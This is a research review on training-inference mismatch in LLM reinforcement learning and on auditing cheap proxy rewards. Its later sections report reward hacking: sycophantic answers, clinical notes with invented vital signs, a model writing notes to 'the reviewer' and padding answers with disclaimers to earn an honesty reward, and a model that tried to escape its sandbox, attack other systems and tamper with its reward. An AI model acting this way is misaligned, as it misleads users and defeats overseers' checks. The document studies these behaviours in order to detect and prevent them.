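Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show what the mismatch adds to the objective, building on work by Marek and Ryabinin. Let $\pi$ be the trainer's policy and $\mu$ the generator's. Each update follows the gradient of $\log \pi$ for the chosen tokens, multiplied by their advantages. If $\pi$ chooses the tokens, this gradient averages to zero before the advantages come in, because probabilities must add up to 1. If $\mu$ chooses them, the average is

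$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[\nabla \log \pi(a)] = -\nabla D_{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

A step in this direction makes the trainer's policy more like the generator's, as distillation would. Suppose the generator gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the trainer gives it 0.5. If the attempt is going well at that point, so that the average advantage is positive, training raises the word's score in proportion to the 0.1 difference. If the attempt is going badly, training lowers the score and widens the gap. In both cases, part of what the model learns comes from rounding errors, whether or not the word was a good choice.

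The standard correction, importance sampling, gives each attempt $y$ a weight. For any quantity $f(y)$ that training averages,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y) f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

The importance ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ gives less weight to attempts that the generator produces too often. In the example, the word appears 60% of the time and gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Its weighted frequency is 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) = 0.5, which matches its probability under the trainer's policy.

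The ratio for a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become huge. The correction is then right on average but very noisy, because a few attempts dominate each update.

### Corrections and what they cost

Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio at a constant $C$, often 2, while masked importance sampling sets any ratio above $C$ to 0. If $C$ is 2 and three tokens have ratios of 0.9, 1.1 and 5, truncation changes the 5 to 2, while masking ignores that token. Developers can apply either method to single tokens or to whole attempts. Both reduce the noise but leave some of the bias.

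*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the extra calculation adds about 25% to the compute used for training, not counting generation. The paper also points out that even a perfect correction would optimize the trainer's version of the policy, whereas users get the generator's version.

Replay prevents the trainer's router from choosing different experts than the generator's router did. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced the mismatch and stabilized training. The developer has to store and transfer the choices, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that replay may introduce its own bias. This is likely because the updated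 model might have picked different experts, so it is trained with a routing it would not use when run.

Qi and colleagues reduced the mismatch itself by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, an older 16-bit format with finer steps but a smaller range. The mismatch over whole attempts became about 24 times smaller, with no loss of speed. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve some of the time. With BF16 and no correction, its training accuracy peaked at 73% and then fell. Truncating token ratios raised the peak to 82% but didn't prevent the collapse. Masking whole attempts kept training stable but slow, with a peak of 95%, and FP16 reached 99%.

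FP16 may not work everywhere. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the trainer's main copy of the parameters in FP16 made the gradients fail numerically. Making the two programs agree exactly is the most thorough remedy, but the same paper puts the average slowdown at a factor of two.

### A control without the mismatch

The cleanest test of the mismatch is in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). Its generator, VeXact, uses the trainer's own model code and always adds numbers in the same order, so its probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard fast generator, using a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs.

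The vLLM run improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a separate mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534.

With GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training reward stayed around 0.93 when VeXact generated the attempts and fell to about 0.4 when vLLM did. GRPO makes several updates per batch, so it needs each token's probability under the policy that wrote it. The reward fell whether the trainer recalculated these probabilities or took them from the generator. Recalculating gives the trainer's probabilities instead of those the generator used to write the tokens. The generator's probabilities are correct, but the trainer still computes the update with its own arithmetic, so the update may not improve the policy when the generator runs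 it. In a short test with the generator's probabilities, 17.3% of tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one, compared with none under VeXact.

Capping the token ratios and rejecting attempts with a large total mismatch brought the vLLM run close to the VeXact one. The researchers repeated the GRPO comparison with other random seeds and a Llama model, and VeXact was consistently more stable. All their tasks were mathematical, however.

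### Generating in 8 or 4 bits

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that 8-bit generation was 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Storing the results for earlier tokens in 8 bits as well raised the dense model's speedup to 44%. The dense model lost noticeable accuracy without a correction, but it closely followed the 16-bit run with token ratios capped at 2.

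The same correction was less reliable for the mixture-of-experts model. One run followed its 16-bit control, but in another with larger batches, the mismatch spiked around step 700, and accuracy and response length dropped sharply. Using 8 bits in the trainer as well prevented this crash and matched the 16-bit run's accuracy, although it didn't noticeably speed up the trainer. But another run that used 8 bits in both programs still collapsed after about 500 steps, because its number format had too small a range for the gradients.

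Gu and colleagues generated attempts with 4-bit parameters. In their method, QaRL, the trainer also calculates probabilities in 4 bits but keeps a 16-bit copy of the parameters for the updates. QaRL also limits the influence of unusual attempts. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, instead adjust the strength of the correction for each batch. A token with ratio $\rho$ gets the weight

$$1 + \alpha\,(\min(\rho, C) - 1)$$

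Setting $\alpha = 0$ applies no correction, and setting $\alpha = 1$ applies ordinary truncation. The method raises $\alpha$ when the mismatch is large and lowers it when the ratios are too noisy to trust.

| Model and test | 16-bit generation | Low-precision generation | Low precision with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QaRL, 30B mixture of experts, mathematics average | 52.1% | 45.7% | 51.2% |
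| QaRL, Qwen3-8B, mathematics average | 51.8% | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| AIS, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.84% | 87.65% | 89.99% |
| AIS, Qwen3-8B, 2025 AIME | 36.70% | 26.81% | 43.33% |
| AIS, Qwen3.5-9B, MATH-500 | 83.20% | 71.00% | 85.60% |

For the 30-billion-parameter model, 4-bit generation made training steps 1.4 times as fast, and they were still 1.3 times as fast with QaRL. AIS kept the speed of 8-bit generation, which was 1.13 to 1.28 times that of 16-bit generation for Qwen3-8B.

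Zhou and colleagues' low-precision runs had no correction. Truncating the ratios brought their model's AIME score back to 34.23%. Gu and colleagues' low-precision run with Qwen3-8B already used truncated ratios and still lost almost eight points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that rounding noise early in training helps a model explore, which might explain why AIS beat 16-bit generation on some tests. Its lead on the AIME is two of 30 problems, which is weak evidence.

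### Rounding errors stay the same, outdated parameters get worse

Li and colleagues separated the effects of low precision and outdated parameters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with three runs per setting. The outdated generator kept its initial parameters throughout. Test accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date 16-bit generator.

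| Correction | 8-bit generator | Outdated generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Subtracting the push to copy the generator | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The 8-bit error stayed at about 2% per token throughout training, so subtracting its average effect was enough to correct for it. The gap caused by outdated parameters grew because each biased update moved the trainer further from the generator, which made the next update more biased.

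Truncating the ratios slows this feedback only while most ratios stay near 1. Li and colleagues track the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. If 90% of tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 10% have a ratio of 5.5, the average ratio is 1 but the effective sample size is 0.31, so 1,000 tokens carry about as much information as 310 equally weighted ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncation began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below 0.5.

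The method gives the generator fresh parameters whenever that happens, and corrects separately for rounding errors and outdated parameters. With this method the larger model finished at 51.9%, compared with 57.6% with an up-to-date generator and 0.5% with truncation alone. Leaving a generator unchanged for 40 steps is a severe test, because asynchronous systems usually limit how old the parameters can get.

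### What a failing model writes

Failures are often obvious in the generated text. Gu and colleagues found that models generating in low precision wrote garbled, repetitive tokens in long responses. One bad token puts the model in a situation it has rarely seen, which makes the next token worse.

These tokens can disrupt training. GRPO limits how much a change in a token's probability can affect an update, but in failed attempts it sets no upper limit on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. An increase of 0.03 gives a ratio of only 1.04 for a likely token that goes from 0.77 to 0.80, but 2.5 for a garbled token that goes from 0.02 to 0.05, so a few garbled tokens can dominate the update. QaRL sets an upper limit and drops whole attempts that exceed it, since the text after the first garbled token is usually spoiled too.

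Training failed differently in Li and colleagues' experiments with outdated parameters. Two of three runs without the refresh became less accurate than before training and gave answers of about 26 tokens. A run with another correction collapsed and produced text until it reached the length limit.

These behaviours were absent or much rarer in the controls, so in a literal sense the training introduced them. But they are symptoms of a model losing its ability to do the task, and they earn little reward. None of these studies reports a model that stayed capable and became more deceptive or more inclined to cheat, though none tested for that. The studies therefore show instability and lost performance, but provide almost no evidence about subtler changes in conduct.

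### How often uncorrected runs do harm

Many uncorrected runs still improve the model. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, with three runs per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
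| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated token ratios | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masked token ratios | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated ratios | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

All three models improved on average without a correction, but by less than with the best correction. Scores on individual tests could still fall, as when Qwen3-30B went from 74.0% to 72.4% on MATH-500. There was no run without mismatch, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap the mismatch caused.

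Yu and colleagues propose a calibrated method that adjusts the cap to the trainer's confidence in each token. Suppose the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of four, with the trainer's being higher. If the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, the ratio of its probability to the other program's is 3.7, but at 0.99 the ratio is only 1.03. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the first ratio and leave the second unchanged, even though the odds differ equally in both cases. The calibrated cap, $1 + 2.3(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$, cuts both.

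A badly chosen correction can be far worse than no correction. Qwen1.5-MoE's average fell to 8.9% when Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, and to 6.0% when they kept the calibrated cap but also raised small ratios.

Nobody seems to have counted how often uncorrected runs fail in ordinary projects, and papers about the mismatch tend to choose settings where it matters. Qiu and colleagues' dense baseline, an uncorrected 16-bit run, trained normally, but some 16-bit runs collapsed in the VeXact experiments and in those of Qi and colleagues. Some of those collapses came only after hundreds of steps, so a successful short run is weak evidence that a longer one will succeed.

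## How much checking a cheap objective needs

Researchers found many of the faults described so far by testing a finished model against the slower objective. A developer who trains on a faster reward to save time or compute can run that test on only a sample of outputs. The easiest sample to collect comes from the model before training, but it can miss errors that training will make common.

### How a rare error takes over

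Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is bad. The reference reward gives good outputs 1 and bad ones 0. A reward altered to save time or compute also gives good outputs 1, but it gives bad ones 1.1. The two rewards agree on 99.9% of the model's current outputs.

Training usually includes a KL penalty with some weight $\beta$, so it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

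where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The best policy has an exact formula. It multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This is because substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

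If $\beta$ is 0.01, the extra 0.1 for a bad output is ten times $\beta$. Bad outputs therefore gain a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over good ones:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 22{,}026}{0.001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.999} = 0.957$$

| Overpayment divided by $\beta$ | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

If 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad, a check of 500 outputs before training has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of finding none. The developer would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An error that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as many checks to find, but its excess score needs to be only 6.9$\beta$ larger for it to make up the same share of outputs after training, because $e^{6.9}$ is about 1,000.

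The formula describes the end of a perfect optimization, and real runs usually stop earlier. A policy also has to produce a bad output before training can reinforce it. But even at the starting rate, a run with 10,000 groups of 16 rollouts would include about 160 bad ones, so training samples the rare outputs far more than the check did. GRPO also removes the scale of reward differences within a group, so it reinforces a lone bad output that gets a reward of 1.1 among good ones as strongly as a lone success among failures.

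### When a cheap reward is safe by design

Developers who replace a reward to save time or compute can almost never avoid the checking by choosing a replacement that can't go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. Two rewards are unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes that reward useless for training.

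The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on what happens at the current step, but it assumes nothing about how the environment behaves. The set of policies must include a region where action probabilities can vary freely in every direction. Sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies contain such regions, so the theorem applies to them too. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds policies close to a given starting policy, so the theorem still applies when a KL penalty is used.

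A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. Suppose a cleaning robot divides its time between sweeping, dusting and resting. The reference reward gives 1 for each minute of sweeping or dusting, while the proxy reward gives 1 for sweeping and 0.9 for dusting. Neither rewards resting. If the robot sweeps for 20 more minutes and dusts for 21 fewer, the proxy reward rises by 1.1 and the reference reward falls by 1. Any difference in the relative weights makes a trade like this possible.

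The result changes if the robot has only finitely many policies. In an example from the paper, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and the owner values all three equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is safe because a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone isn't safe, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. The attic-and-bedroom reward also stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, then scores higher than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (0.5 versus 1).

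Potential-based bonuses fall under the theorem's exception for rewards that rank policies identically, because they add the same amount to every policy's total. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the complete list of changes that keep the ranking in a given environment: adding potential-based bonuses, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and shifting reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Length penalties and summed step scores are not on the list.

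A hackable reward may still cause no trouble. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, and point out that it makes a reward for washing dishes hackable if some policy would wash fewer dishes and solve climate change instead. No one loses anything when training fails to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which optimizing deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

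Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a looser test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and count it as hacked only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know, but applying it requires measuring the true reward after optimization.

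### Choosing which outputs to check

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs experts should score when a developer can afford to have only a few scored. The developer uses those scores to correct a cheap judge, usually a language model, and then trains on the corrected version.

Their main result limits how far the trained model can fall short of one trained on the true reward $h$, when both have the same KL penalty:

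$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{1}{2\beta} \times C \times \text{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

Here $r$ is the corrected judge and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the developer drew the checked outputs. The variance measures the judge's remaining errors on outputs drawn from $\rho$. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio, for any output, of how often a model might write it after training to how often it appears under $\rho$. In the example above, training makes the bad outputs 957 times as common as in an ordinary sample, so $C$ is at least 957.

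Checking ordinary outputs is therefore wasteful as well as unreliable. The researchers analyse a model with $K$ different bad outputs that together make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of what it writes. Each label corrects the judge only on the output it is attached to. Ordinary sampling then needs on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels, while the best possible method needs about $K \log K$. With ten bad outputs and $\epsilon = 0.001$, finding all ten takes about 29,000 ordinary samples on average, compared with about 59 from a sampler that draws bad outputs half the time.

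Their method, envelope sampling, considers every reward within a set distance of the judge. For each output, it asks what is the highest probability that a model trained on any of these rewards could give it:

$$\bar\pi(x) = \max_{f}\, \pi_f(x)$$

It then draws outputs in proportion to these maximum probabilities, which makes the worst-case $C$ as small as possible. The guarantee assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within the set distance, which a developer usually can't verify.

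The developer first trains a model on the uncorrected judge, then samples from that model, favouring outputs that it rarely produces. Much of the benefit comes from the training. In the example, one output from the trained model would reveal the fault with 96% probability, while 500 from the starting model would probably not reveal it. Favouring rare outputs helps when the judge overrates some bad outputs more than others, because the most overrated kind crowds out the rest, which would become common only after the developer had fixed the first fault. Favouring rare outputs also helps when the judge underrates good outputs, since the trained model seldom produces them.

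### Agreeable answers and invented vital signs

The first experiment used 58 trivia questions. A Qwen model chose between the right answer and a wrong one that the user had said they believed, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model started with an error rate of 3.1%. The researchers computed the effect of training from the formula for $\pi^*$ instead of training the model, so the experiment tests the choice of labels in isolation. The table shows error rates for different values of $1/\beta$, which measures how hard training pushes towards the reward.

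| $1/\beta$ | Uncorrected judge | 64 ordinary labels | 64 envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

With 256 labels and $1/\beta$ at 4, envelope sampling reduced the error to 2.1%, while ordinary sampling reduced it only to 33.5%. Envelope sampling drew right and wrong answers about equally often because the allowed error in the judge was large enough to make either answer nearly certain. Labelling every answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

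In the second experiment, the team trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other invented readings. The judge gave it full marks. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, served as the reference in place of physicians. For each method, the team labelled eight notes, had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions based on them, and did three training runs of 128 updates each.

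| Model | Quality according to the reference | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Trained after ordinary labels | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Trained after envelope labels | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The worse model gets the higher score from the original judge. The comparison is well controlled, because the two methods differed only in which notes the team labelled. Envelope sampling prevented the damage here, but its gain in note quality over the untrained model is too small to distinguish from chance.

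A simpler method did just as well. It labelled notes drawn directly from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, without favouring unlikely notes, and quality after 64 updates was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for envelope sampling and 0.589 for ordinary sampling. Envelope sampling was clearly better only in simulations where the judge scored bad outputs too highly by different amounts. Many developers may therefore benefit from doing a trial run on the uncorrected reward and checking the resulting model's outputs. The occasional slow attack in adversarial training works for a similar reason, since it tests the network that training has produced so far.

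### What the checks cost

Trial runs use compute, and so do runs that the developer has to discard. The Olmo team ran an extra three weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A cheaper objective that cut this by 30% would save $68,000, or $48,000 after an assumed $20,000 for labels and audits. If each failed run had to be repeated with the reference objective, the cheaper objective would lose money on average once more than 21% of runs failed. This estimate excludes the harm from unnoticed failures, which could be much larger than the cost of the run.

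Expert labels are often the most expensive part of checking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had experts label 2,156 of 15,247 attempts at games and other simulated tasks, and said that labelling the rest would be prohibitively expensive.

Automated checks are much cheaper. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) estimate that a leading language model can read one attempt by an agent for about a cent. Their detector, a network with 14 million parameters, costs roughly a ten-thousandth of that. At a setting where 5% of honest attempts triggered a false alarm, the detector caught 83% of hacks and the language model caught 71%.

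Even a 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when hacks are rare. If 160 of 160,000 rollouts contained hacks, such a detector would flag about 133 of them along with 8,000 good rollouts, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be real. At five minutes per flag, a person would need nearly 700 hours to review them, while having the language model read all the rollouts would cost $1,600.

The small detector also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, the detector caught only 9% of hacks, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. A change to the training objective that makes reasoning shorter or less candid could therefore save training compute but make audits less effective.

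### Loopholes that outpaced repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, gives a rare account of the work this checking takes at a large developer. The company used an automated system to review its reinforcement-learning environments, meaning the tasks together with the software that runs and scores them. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. People had to decide on each flagged environment, and reward hacks and faulty set-ups began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. *SimHack* cites the post as evidence that loopholes can appear faster than developers repair them.

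In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also been earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments.

In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after repair. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

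To find out what such flaws can do, the company trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave as much. A control trained for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would have made the comparison stronger, but the post doesn't describe one. The post also doesn't show that the flaws came from attempts to save time or compute, though producing environments rapidly clearly strained the checks.

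Anthropic wrote the post after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and it suspects that flawed environments contributed. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic says it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At a cent each, these reviews would cost $92,000, and reviewing all 481 million would cost $4.8 million. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because they had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.
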